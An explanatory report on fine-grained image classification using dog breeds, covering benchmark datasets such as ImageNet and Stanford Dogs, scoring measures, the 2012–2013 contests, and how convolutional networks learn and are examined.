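# Dog breeds as a test of machine vision: how deep networks recognise fine-grained classes and how well they generalise

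## What is fine-grained image classification?

Fine-grained image classification is a task in computer vision, the use of computers to extract information from images. A system receives a photograph and names its class, choosing among classes that all belong to one familiar category, such as breeds of dog or species of bird. Ordinary image classification includes telling a dog from an aeroplane, while the fine-grained kind includes telling a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier, when the clearest difference is that the Norwich's ears stand up and the Norfolk's fold over. Nearly all systems that do this today are deep neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on example photographs.

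### Photographs, classes and labels

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Each cell, or pixel, holds three numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture 200 pixels wide and 200 high has 200 × 200 × 3 = 120,000 numbers. If the dog takes a step to the left, most of those numbers change even though the breed is the same, which is roughly why nobody can write a rule such as "if pixel 5,017 is brown, answer beagle".

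A class is one of the answers the system can give, and a label is the class that people have recorded for a particular photograph. An ordinary classifier has to choose from a closed list, so it assigns even a mongrel, or a breed missing from the list, to one of the listed breeds. The computer identifies classes by number, which avoids confusion between names such as "Cardigan", a corgi, and "cardigan", a garment. Both are among the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photo collection used in much of the work on dogs.

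Researchers divide labelled photographs into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how often its answers match the labels. A large enough network could memorise the training photographs and their labels, so high accuracy on them is little evidence that it can classify new ones.

The usual assumption is that the training and test sets come from the same source, meaning that every photograph is an independent draw from one distribution. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of the yearly ImageNet competition arranged this by gathering extra photographs with the same procedure used for the training images, then splitting the new ones at random into two evaluation sets. When the assumption holds, the accuracy *p* on *n* test photographs estimates the accuracy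 on other photographs from the same source, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a system that scores 90 per cent on 8,580 photographs, the size of the best-known dog test, that is about 0.3 percentage points. For one breed with 50 test photographs it is about 4 points, so a ranking of the hardest breeds is somewhat uncertain. The formula does not cover accuracy on photographs from a different source.

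### Basic and subordinate categories

A Border terrier is also a terrier, a dog and an animal. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that one level in such a hierarchy, which they called the basic level, has a special status. It is the most general level at which the members of a category still share many attributes. Superordinate categories, such as furniture, are more general, and their members have little in common. A subordinate category, such as kitchen chair, is more specific but shares most of its attributes with other kinds of chair.

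In their first experiment, 200 students listed attributes for 90 named things, and the researchers kept any attribute that at least six people had given for the same name. "Furniture" had 3 attributes. Tables, lamps and chairs averaged 9, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chair and floor lamp averaged 10.3, only 1.3 more. Among living things, most of the attributes likewise came with the broad names bird, fish and tree, although the researchers had expected maple, trout and cardinal to be basic, based on anthropologists' work on plant names. "Bird" alone had 11 attributes, and cardinal, eagle or sparrow added fewer than four.

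Dogs were not among the test items, because English speakers often use "animal" to mean "mammal", which confuses the most general level of the hierarchy. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested the hierarchy of animal, dog and beagle with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts. When the experts named pictures from the other group's field as fast as they could, they used the basic-level word on 76 per cent of trials. Within their own fields, bird experts named the kind of bird on 74 per cent of trials, but dog experts named the breed on only 40 per cent. Tanaka and Taylor attributed the gap to differences between the hobbies. Birdwatchers need to identify birds quickly, while dog people tend to handle, groom and breed one or two breeds, and only one of the experts had direct experience of the breeds in the pictures. In a separate speed test, experts confirmed a subordinate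 name as quickly as a basic one. The basic level therefore depends partly on the viewer's expertise.

Fine-grained classification is classification at the subordinate level, below basic categories such as dog. Terrier and Border terrier both fall below dog, though one is more specific than the other. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (Park, Wang and Yu, 2025) therefore distinguishes basic, subordinate and fine-grained levels, as in dog, corgi and Pembroke. The middle level is the least settled. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts ImageNet's dogs into groups such as 26 terriers and 2 corgis, but its groups overlap. The Boston bull, for example, appears both with the pugs and boxers and among 31 toy dogs. The dog benchmarks avoid this problem by using only the most specific level as classes.

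### How to score the guesses

A classifier gives every class a score, so its answers form a ranked list. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test photographs whose label is the first guess. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose label appears anywhere in the first five. Suppose a system sees four dogs:

| Label | Guesses, best first | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border terrier | Border terrier, Irish terrier, cairn, Norfolk terrier, Lakeland terrier | right | right |
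| Norfolk terrier | Norwich terrier, Norfolk terrier, cairn, Australian terrier, Border terrier | wrong | right |
| Beagle | English foxhound, Walker hound, beagle, basset, bluetick | wrong | right |
| Whippet | Italian greyhound, Saluki, borzoi, Ibizan hound, Scottish deerhound | wrong | wrong |

Its top-1 accuracy is 1/4, or 25 per cent, and its top-5 accuracy 3/4, or 75 per cent.

The competition's organisers allowed five guesses because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, even when it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. Nothing in the picture shows which fruit the label names, but with five guesses the system can name both.

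A system can get a perfect top-5 score on look-alike classes without being able to tell them apart, because top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if any of its five guesses is right. ImageNet has five retriever classes: golden, Labrador, flat-coated, curly-coated and Chesapeake Bay. Suppose a system recognises retrievers but cannot distinguish the breeds, so it lists the same five names in the same order for every retriever photograph. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, which makes 250 retriever photographs. The system would get all 250 right on top-5 accuracy but only 50 on top-1 accuracy, the same as random guessing among the five breeds would average.

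The organisers also tried a hierarchical error, which penalised a mistake more heavily the higher in the category tree the predicted and true classes shared an ancestor. Mistaking one terrier for another therefore carried a smaller penalty than mistaking a terrier for a container ship. They dropped both this measure and top-1 error after finding that all the measures ranked the competitors in the same order. Because that finding concerned whole systems tested on 1,000 varied classes, it does not show that top-5 accuracy measures how well a system tells retrievers apart.

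Some early work on breeds used a third measure, mean average precision, which is calculated for each class separately and then averaged. For example, a system might rank six photographs, three of Border terriers and three of Norfolk terriers, by its score for "Border terrier". If the true Border terriers come 1st, 3rd and 6th, the shares of Border terriers among the photographs up to each of those places are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The average of these shares, 0.72, is the average precision for that class. If the system then ranks the same photographs by its score for "Norfolk terrier" and the true ones come 2nd, 3rd and 4th, the shares are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.64. The mean average precision over both classes is 0.68.

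Mean average precision measures how close to the top of each ranked list a system places the right photographs. A perfect ranking scores 1, or 100 per cent. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), a summary of one team's entry for the 2012 competition, reports a mean average precision of 24.59 per cent on dog breeds. This does not mean that the system named one dog in four correctly, because the score is not a proportion of correct answers.

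### Where the photographs come from

The full ImageNet dataset contains about 14 million images in 21,841 classes taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of categories. Most research uses the competition's 1,000-class subset, which this report calls "ImageNet" from here on. Since 2012 the subset has had 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so papers usually report accuracy on the validation images.

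To find pictures of a whippet, the ImageNet team queried search engines for "whippet", then for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and then for translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Non-specialist workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, read a definition of the class and voted on whether each picture fitted it. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the earlier classes with dog breeds to make the test more fine-grained. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) argues that a collection in which more than a tenth of the classes are dogs may reflect the outlook of dog owners better than it reflects the world.

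Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet, is the standard test for dog breeds alone. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues, in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, took the lowest-level categories under *Canis familiaris* in ImageNet's tree and left out mixed ones such as "puppy". They discarded pictures smaller than 200 × 200 pixels, compared the rest with Wikipedia's pictures of the breed, and removed duplicates and any that were very blurred, largely hidden or in extreme close-up. That left 20,580 photographs in 120 classes. The training set has 100 photographs from each class, 12,000 in all, and the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists the other 8,580 as the test set. Khosla and colleagues also defined smaller training sets of 15, 30 and 60 photographs per class, so that others could measure how much accuracy depends on the number of examples.

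The published files do not quite match the description. Meta-Album, a collection of image datasets, reports between 148 and 252 photographs per class and a smallest picture of 100 × 105 pixels. If that is right, some pictures are below the size limit, and the test set holds between 48 and 152 photographs per breed, despite the stated minimum of 50. This unevenness matters a little for scoring, because the breed with the most test photographs counts about three times as much towards plain top-1 accuracy as the breed with the fewest. Some researchers therefore average the accuracies for each breed. A more serious concern is that the photographs come from ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test pictures.

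The Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset covers fewer breeds, 25 of dog and 12 of cat, with 7,349 photographs, or about 200 per breed. In *Cats and Dogs*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues collected pictures from Google's image search, breed groups on the photo site Flickr, and Catster and Dogster, two social networks for pet owners. They started with 2,000 to 2,500 candidates per breed and removed grey-scale and badly lit pictures, pets that were off-centre or wearing clothes, and second pictures of the same animal. Without the last rule, a network could identify a dog's breed in the test set by remembering the same dog from the training set. They then split each breed at random, with about 100 photographs for training and validation and 100 for testing. Stanford Dogs has no rule against clothes, and many of its pictures include people, so the Oxford photographs are generally tidier.

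Three other collections come up less often. Tsinghua Dogs, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, has about 70,000 photographs in 130 classes. CUB-200-2011, the usual test for birds, has 200 classes, with 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs, according to Park and colleagues. The iNaturalist datasets draw on a website where members post and identify wild plants and animals. A reduced version from 2021 has 10,000 classes and half a million training photographs.

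### Why the counts of dog classes disagree

Published counts of ImageNet's dog classes vary, mostly because of wild animals. ImageNet's published class list contains 118 kinds of domestic dog, plus the dingo, the dhole (a wild dog of Asia) and the African hunting dog, for a total of 121. Russakovsky and colleagues write of "120 different breeds", probably with Stanford Dogs in mind, since a trial contest on its 120 classes ran alongside the 2012 competition. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) counts 126 "dog-related" classes, which is hard to reproduce because adding the three wolves and the coyote to the 121 gives 125, and adding the four foxes as well gives 129.

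Stanford Dogs also includes the three wild animals. *CS109 Final Project* sorted the dataset's 120 classes into broader groups and had to make a separate group for the dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog. That leaves 117 domestic classes, one fewer than ImageNet, and the missing class appears to be the dalmatian. At least two of the wild animals should have been excluded under the stated selection rule, since the dhole and the African hunting dog do not belong to *Canis familiaris*. An accuracy reported "on 120 breeds" therefore covers 117 kinds of domestic dog and three wild animals.

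## Why are dog breeds a useful test of machine perception?

Dog breeds are difficult to classify because many breeds look alike and dogs of the same breed can look very different. A system that does well has to respond to small differences between breeds and ignore larger differences between individual dogs and between photographs. Dogs are also convenient to study. Liu, Kanazawa and colleagues (2012) noted in *Dog Breed Classification Using Part Localization* that dogs are possibly the most photographed species after humans, so image search engines can supply millions of pictures.

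### Differences between breeds and within them

Khosla and colleagues gave two pairs of breeds as examples of close resemblance. The basset hound and the bloodhound have similar faces but different colours, while the Japanese spaniel and the papillon have similar colours but different faces. A system that relied on colour alone would distinguish the first pair well but the second badly.

Dogs of the same breed also vary in appearance. The same collection has beagles of different ages, Blenheim spaniels in different poses and Shih-Tzus of different colours. Owners add to the variety by clipping a dog's coat, letting it grow or dressing the dog up. *Fine-grained Categorization* illustrates both difficulties with nearly identical huskies of different breeds and Great Danes with very different coats.

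Some breeds, such as the Chihuahua and the Saint Bernard, are easy to tell apart. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) scored datasets by how closely their classes resemble one another, and found that those usually called fine-grained always contained a large subset of classes that were easier to separate than the classes in some ordinary datasets. Average accuracy over 120 breeds is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a system separates breeds that look alike.

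### Signal and nuisance variation

An invented example shows how the two difficulties interact. Suppose a system measures only a dog's ear length, as a percentage of its head length. Breed A averages 60 and breed B averages 70. Within each breed the measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the averages are *d* = 1 standard deviation apart. If both breeds are equally common, the best rule is to answer "A" below 65 and "B" above it.

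The rule misclassifies any dog whose measurement is more than half a standard deviation from its breed's average in the direction of the other breed. In general, the error rate is Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below *x*. At *d* = 1 this is about 31 per cent, not much better than the 50 per cent from guessing. If the standard deviation were 2.5 instead of 10 and the breeds' averages stayed the same, *d* would be 4 and the error rate only 2.3 per cent.

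The gap between the breeds' averages is the signal, and the spread around each average is nuisance variation. This spread comes from anything that changes the measurement without changing the breed, such as the dog's age, its haircut or the camera angle. A system can improve by finding a trait on which the breeds differ more, or by measuring the same trait in a way that is less sensitive to nuisance variation, for example by turning every face upright first.

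It can also combine traits. If *k* traits each have *d* = 1 and vary independently within a breed, they are together equivalent to one trait with *d* = √*k*, so sixteen of them would reduce the error rate to 2.3 per cent. But real traits tend to vary together. A puppy may have short ears, muzzle and legs, and all three can make it look like the same wrong breed. If every pair of traits has a correlation of *ρ* within each breed, and all the traits are larger in breed B, the combined separation is √(*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)). For sixteen traits with *ρ* = 0.5, that is about 1.4, and the error rate is still about 25 per cent.

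Errors become more common with more than two breeds. A breed whose average on a single trait lies between those of two others can be mistaken for either, which doubles its error rate to 62 per cent at *d* = 1 and 4.6 per cent at *d* = 4. ImageNet has more than two dozen terriers, so some breeds are easily confused with several others.

### Why the background should matter less

The background of a photograph should be of little help in identifying a dog's breed. Domestic dogs live with people, and Khosla and colleagues reported that many of the Stanford Dogs photographs were taken in man-made surroundings. Almost any breed may appear on a sofa, for example. Habitat can be more helpful in recognising wild animals, since a photograph of open sea is more likely to show a whale than a camel.

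Gosselin, Murray and colleagues (2014) made the same argument about fine-grained tasks generally in *Revisiting the Fisher vector for fine-grained classification*. They held that the background is valuable context when classes are very different, but that it rarely distinguishes similar classes and so acts as noise. Even when the background should help little, a network can still pick up accidental patterns in it. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) found that a model partly used grass and the tops of people's heads to separate Alaskan malamutes from Siberian huskies.

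### Chance, near misses and missing breeds

A system that guesses at random among 120 breeds is right 0.83 per cent of the time. Gosselin and colleagues list one entry to a 2013 contest that scored 0.82 per cent on dogs, so it had apparently learned nothing about them. Because random guessing scores so low, it is easy to see when a system has learned something, though it may not be much. For example, a system that could sort the breeds into twelve groups of ten look-alikes, but could not tell the breeds within a group apart, would still score 10 per cent by guessing within each group.

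The kind of mistake is informative too, since a system that calls a Siberian husky an Eskimo dog has recognised more about the animal than one that calls it a Chihuahua. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* puts the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog in one group of six husky-like classes, so a program can count near misses automatically. The count depends on how people drew the groups. For instance, Border terriers and Chihuahuas are both in the toy dog group, so confusing them would also count as a near miss.

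A classifier can identify a dog correctly only if the dog's breed is on its list of possible answers, but Stanford Dogs has no mixed breeds and omits many recognised ones. *Multi-Attention Multi-Class Constraint for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2018) introduced Dogs-in-the-Wild, a collection of 299,458 photographs in 362 categories. A classifier limited to the 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs would be wrong about at least 242 of these categories.

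### The 2012 dog task

Before ImageNet, the standard yearly contest in object recognition was PASCAL VOC, which began in 2005. It had 20 classes, one of which covered all dogs. Russakovsky and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, which has separate classes for many breeds. In 2012, the ImageNet competition included a trial contest on dog breeds as its third task.

Under the ImageNet (2012) rules, each test photograph came with a box around the dog to be classified. The system had to score its confidence that the dog belonged to each breed, and the main measure was mean average precision. Because the box showed where the dog was, the system did not have to find it or work out anything else about the scene. Tests without boxes require little more understanding of the scene, since a system can correctly answer "beagle" without detecting that the beagle is asleep next to a child.

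Three teams entered. The results that ImageNet published give these as their best scores:

| Team | Approach | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ISI, University of Tokyo | Fisher vectors built from colour, edges and overall layout | 32.3% |
| XRCE/INRIA, from Xerox's European research centre and a French research institute | Fisher vectors built from edges and colour, without using the box | 31.0% |
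| University of Jena, with a member at Berkeley | Shape, colour and texture of the cut-out dog, plus a head detector | 24.6% |

All three teams started from descriptors, which are hand-designed formulas that summarise small patches of an image. The best known, SIFT, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a patch. A Fisher vector combines the descriptors from a whole photograph into one long list of numbers that records how they differ from those of typical patches in the training set. A classifier then scores each breed with a weighted sum of these numbers.

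None of the three used a convolutional network. The University of Toronto's team, SuperVision, won the main classification task with such a network, later known as AlexNet. Using only the supplied training data, it had a top-5 error of 16.4 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the next team. SuperVision did not enter the dog task, so the scores near 32 per cent show how well hand-designed descriptors performed by 2012. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that AlexNet separated dogs from other classes but frequently confused one type of dog with another, a weakness that a test with a single dog class would have missed.

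The Jena team built a head detector as an early attempt to deal with nuisance variation. A dog's body bends into many shapes, so the team looked for the head, which it considered the easiest part to find reliably. Nobody had marked the heads in the training photographs, so the team could not train an ordinary detector. Instead, the program searched each picture for three circles that formed a triangle, which were assumed to be the eyes and nose. It then computed an extra set of SIFT descriptors from that region. The method failed when the dog had dark fur, was badly lit or was not facing the camera.

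*Fine-grained Categorization*, the team's own summary, says that the head detector improved accuracy considerably. On the validation photographs, SIFT descriptors from the whole dog reached a mean average precision of 19.3 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for descriptors from the head alone and 4.8 per cent for colour alone. All the features together reached 25.2 per cent, but this gain of about 6 points over the whole-dog descriptors came from several additions at once. The two teams that finished ahead also described no head detector, so the contest was weak evidence that looking at parts of the dog helps.

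### Finding the face first

Liu and colleagues ran a better test of the idea in the same year. They chose dogs because every breed has eyes, ears and a nose, but the shape and position of these parts vary widely. If a program could find the corresponding parts on a bulldog and a beagle, it could compare the two dogs part by part. They collected 8,351 photographs of 133 breeds recognised by the American Kennel Club, and paid workers to mark eight points on each face, including the eyes, the nose and the tips of the ears.

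Their system first searches the photograph at different positions, sizes and angles for a dog's face. It then locates the eyes and nose by combining a separate detector for each part with the arrangements seen on the marked faces. Ears are harder to find because they differ so much between breeds. For each candidate breed, the system picks the ten marked dogs of that breed whose eyes and nose line up best with this dog's, and uses their ears to predict where this dog's ears would be if it belonged to that breed. It computes descriptors at these places, adds a summary of the face's colours, and scores the breed on the best match among the ten.

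Liu and colleagues' system identified the correct breed on its first guess in 67 per cent of 3,575 test photographs, and within its first ten guesses in more than 93 per cent. Three existing methods scored 54, 49 and 36 per cent on the first guess when given the same detected faces, and all scored below 20 per cent when given the whole photograph. Much of the improvement therefore came from finding the face, which removes variation in position and size along with most of the background. Aligning the parts of the face also helped, since the team's own descriptors did worse when placed on a regular grid over the face.

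The 67 per cent result is not comparable with results on Stanford Dogs, because Liu and colleagues kept only photographs that showed both of the dog's eyes, which excluded many of the awkward poses that make Stanford Dogs difficult.

### Dogs against birds, cars and shoes

In 2013 a separate contest replaced the dog task. ImageNet (2013) described the new contest as targeting categories that are similar in both appearance and meaning. It covered aircraft, birds, cars, dogs and shoes, so dogs can be compared directly with other fine-grained subjects. Gosselin and colleagues, whose team won, scored 52.9 per cent on dogs when a box marked the animal, compared with 71.7 per cent on birds and 87.8 per cent on cars. Dogs were also the lowest-scoring subject for each of the other four entries in the top five overall.

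A lack of examples does not explain the gap, because the contest supplied an average of 221 training photographs per dog breed but only 50 per bird species. The number of classes may explain part of the gap for birds, which had only 83, but cars had 196. The winners also simplified one half of their system for dogs to reduce computation, which probably reduced its accuracy. Even so, the ranking fits the view that dogs are difficult because of variation within breeds. Cars of one model leave the factory with the same shape and do not change posture as dogs do.

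Progress on the original 2012 task was slower. *Benchmarking Large-Scale Fine-Grained Categorization* (Long, 2014) reported a mean average precision of 37.9 per cent, 5.7 points above the winning entry. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented GoogLeNet, a convolutional network with 22 layers. Its first illustration shows a Siberian husky beside an Eskimo dog. Szegedy and colleagues used the pair to explain that larger networks are expensive to train because they need more labelled photographs, and labelling classes this similar can require experts. In a later version of the paper, they added to the caption that they think telling the two apart requires specialist knowledge.

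## How does a convolutional network tell two breeds apart?

A convolutional network computes a list of quantities, called features, from the pixels of a photograph and then combines them into one score per breed. People design the sequence of calculations, and training sets the numbers used in it. GoogLeNet, built by Szegedy and colleagues, is a good example because other researchers have since examined its parts closely, usually under the name InceptionV1.

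If a convolutional network misidentifies a photograph of a Pembroke corgi, it will most likely label it a Cardigan, the other breed of corgi, which has a similar low body and foxlike face. A Cardigan has a long tail and large, rounded ears, while a Pembroke usually has a very short tail and more pointed ears.

### From pixels to features

The first layer consists of filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers, called weights, that the network slides across the photograph. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel underneath, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. This operation is called a convolution, and its result is large wherever the pixels match the pattern of the weights.

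For example, this patch of 4 × 4 pixels shows the sloping edge of the corgi's pale ear (200) against a dark background (20), using brightness alone instead of three colours:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Row 2 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 3 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 4 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A 3 × 3 filter in which each row is −1, 0, 1 subtracts the brightness on its left from the brightness on its right, so it responds to edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. In the lower left corner of the patch, the filter covers rows 2 to 4 and columns 1 to 3. The right-hand column adds up to 600 and the left-hand column to 60, so with a bias of −200 the response is 600 − 60 − 200 = 340. The responses in the other three positions are 160 (upper left), 160 (upper right) and −20 (lower right).

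The network then applies a non-linearity, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0). The −20 becomes 0 and the other three responses stay the same. Without a non-linearity between layers, any number of them could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. With it, a network can combine conditions. If *a* and *b* are each 1 when some pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, which no weighted sum of *a* and *b* can achieve.

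Max pooling then keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. For the 2 × 2 block of responses above, the result is 340. Pooling makes the grid smaller and the exact position of the edge less important. If the dog moves slightly, the filter's response shifts too, but the pooled value stays the same as long as the strongest response remains within the neighbourhood.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs and measured how the features in their network changed. Small changes to the photographs greatly altered the features in the first layer but had less effect near the top. The final output was stable when they shifted or enlarged the object, though generally not when they rotated it.

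A layer has many filters, and each produces its own grid of responses, called a feature map. Each filter in the next layer takes all of these maps as input. In GoogLeNet's second stage, for instance, a 3 × 3 filter takes in 64 maps and so has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. It can respond to a particular arrangement of edges and colours, and filters in later layers can respond to combinations of these arrangements.

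Each layer also draws on a larger part of the photograph. The part that can affect a single response is its receptive field. After GoogLeNet's first convolution and pooling, each response depends on a square 11 pixels wide, and neighbouring responses are centred 4 pixels apart. A 3 × 3 filter on top of them therefore covers 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. The table gives the sizes of the grids from Szegedy and colleagues' description, with the receptive fields that follow from their filter sizes:

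| Stage of GoogLeNet | Grid | Feature maps | Largest receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 colours | 1 pixel |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 × 7 |
| Second convolution | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 × 19 |
| Layer 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 × 91 |
| Layer 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 × 171 |
| Layer 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | whole photograph |

From layer 3a onwards, each numbered layer applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters in parallel and joins their outputs. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process patterns of several sizes at once, though they chose these filter sizes mostly for convenience.

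### From features to a breed

After the last convolution, the network has 1,024 feature maps of 7 × 7 responses. Global average pooling replaces each map with the average of its 49 responses, leaving a list of 1,024 features. If a map responds to pointed ears with a value of 7 at seven positions and 0 elsewhere, its average is 1.0, wherever the ears are in the picture.

The final linear layer gives each class a raw score, or logit. If *f*ₖ is the value of feature *k*, and *w*ᵢₖ is the weight that connects it to class *i*, the logit is *z*ᵢ = Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ*f*ₖ, plus a bias. Here is an invented case with three features, three classes and no bias:

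| Feature | Value in this photograph | Weight for Pembroke | Weight for Cardigan | Weight for beagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low body and foxlike face | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Pointed ears | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Long tail | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Logit** | | **4.0** | **3.2** | **0** |

The body and face contribute most to the Pembroke's score, but they add the same amount to the Cardigan's, so they don't help separate the two breeds. The 0.8 difference between the scores comes entirely from the ears (+1.2) and the tail (−0.4). In general, only features with different weights for two breeds affect which breed scores higher. A network with a thousand features can therefore depend on just a few of them to separate a pair like this.

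The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The exponentials of 4.0, 3.2 and 0 are 54.6, 24.5 and 1, which add up to 80.1. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of about 0.68 for Pembroke, 0.31 for Cardigan and 0.01 for beagle. The ratio between any two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Pembroke's logit is 0.8 higher than Cardigan's, so Pembroke is exp(0.8) ≈ 2.2 times as probable.

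### How training changes the filters

Training starts from small or random weights and improves them by comparing the network's probabilities with the labels. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −Σᵢ *y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Since only one *y*ᵢ is nonzero, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. For the Pembroke it is −ln 0.68 ≈ 0.38. The loss would have been 1.18 if the label had been Cardigan and 4.38 if it had been beagle.

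To reduce the loss, the training procedure needs its gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each number in the network changes. The gradient on the logits is especially simple. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives *L* = ln Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) − *z*ₜ, where *t* is the labelled class. The derivative of the first term with respect to *z*ᵢ is exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), which is *p*ᵢ again. The second term contributes −1 for the labelled class and nothing for the rest. Therefore:

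∂*L*/∂*z*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ

For the three classes this gives −0.32, 0.31 and 0.01. The procedure, called gradient descent, moves each number a small step against its gradient, so it raises the Pembroke's logit and lowers the other two. The Cardigan's logit receives about 96 per cent of the downward push, because the network already gives the beagle almost no probability.

An untrained network would give all three classes about the same probability, so the downward push would be equal for the Cardigan and the beagle. With 1,000 classes, the Cardigan would receive only 1/999 of the total downward push. Much of the early learning therefore separates corgis from aeroplanes, teapots and other dogs. Once the network can do that, most of the remaining signal from corgi photographs concerns the other corgi breed. The signal also fades as the network becomes more confident in the right answer, because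 *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ approaches zero.

The gradients on the features show the same effect. The gradient on feature *k* is Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*w*ᵢₖ, which in this example is −0.01 for the body and face, −0.38 for the pointed ears and 0.64 for the long tail. The gradient for the body and face is almost zero because the contributions from the Pembroke and Cardigan logits nearly cancel. The other two gradients adjust earlier filters to respond more to this dog's ears and less to whatever produced the weak tail response. The calculation isn't restricted to features of the dog, so if the Pembrokes in the training set stood on grass more often, it would strengthen a grass feature in the same way.

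Backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry the gradient back through the layers. Average pooling divides the gradient on a feature equally among the 49 positions. A ReLU passes the gradient on where its output was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max pooling sends the gradient only to the position that supplied the maximum. At a convolution, the gradient on a weight is the sum, over all positions, of the gradient on the response multiplied by the input under that weight.

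In the ear patch, the pooled value of 340 came from the lower left position. Suppose the gradient at that position is −0.01. The filter's bottom right weight multiplied a pixel of 200 there, so its gradient is −2, and the bottom left weight multiplied a pixel of 20, so its gradient is −0.2. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.01, the first weight changes from 1 to 1.02 and the second from −1 to −0.998. Once all nine weights have changed in this way, the same patch produces a response of about 360 instead of 340.

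One such step improves the network very little, so training repeats it many times. Zeiler and Fergus updated their network's weights after every 128 photographs and went through ImageNet's training set 70 times. This took about 700,000 updates and 12 days on one graphics processor. The features in the lower layers settled within a few passes, but those in the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 passes.

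This procedure does not name the features. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks*, point out that backpropagation determines how to change the weights but does not specify what an intermediate layer should produce. "Pointed ears" and "long tail" were invented for the example. Researchers have to examine a real network after training to find out what it computes.

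### What individual feature maps respond to

Zeiler and Fergus examined an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet. They picked a strong response in one feature map, set all other responses in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, back to the pixels. Max pooling discards the positions of its maxima, so they recorded those positions during the forward pass and used them in the reverse pass. This produced an image of the structures in the photograph that had caused the response. They did this for each map's nine strongest responses in the validation photographs.

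The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to textures such as mesh. Some maps in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs. In the fifth, some responded to whole objects, including dogs in varied poses. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common and could easily have been misinterpreted on their own, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

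In a second test, they slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the network's answer at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. This is better evidence than a visualisation because it shows that changing part of the picture changes the answer. But it only shows that the face helps to separate a Pomeranian from a tennis ball. Separating a Pomeranian from another small, fluffy dog might depend on a much smaller area.

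A third test examined whether the network matched the same parts across different dogs, a correspondence that Liu and colleagues had built into their breed classifier by hand. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of each face, and checked whether the features changed in a consistent direction. On their measure, where lower means more consistent, the fifth layer scored 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen areas. The network had apparently learned some correspondence between the eyes and noses of different dogs, although nobody had marked these parts. In the seventh layer the difference almost disappeared (0.068 to 0.069 for the face parts, 0.073 for random areas), which they suggested might be because the upper layers were distinguishing breeds. Five photographs are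 too few for the test to be conclusive.

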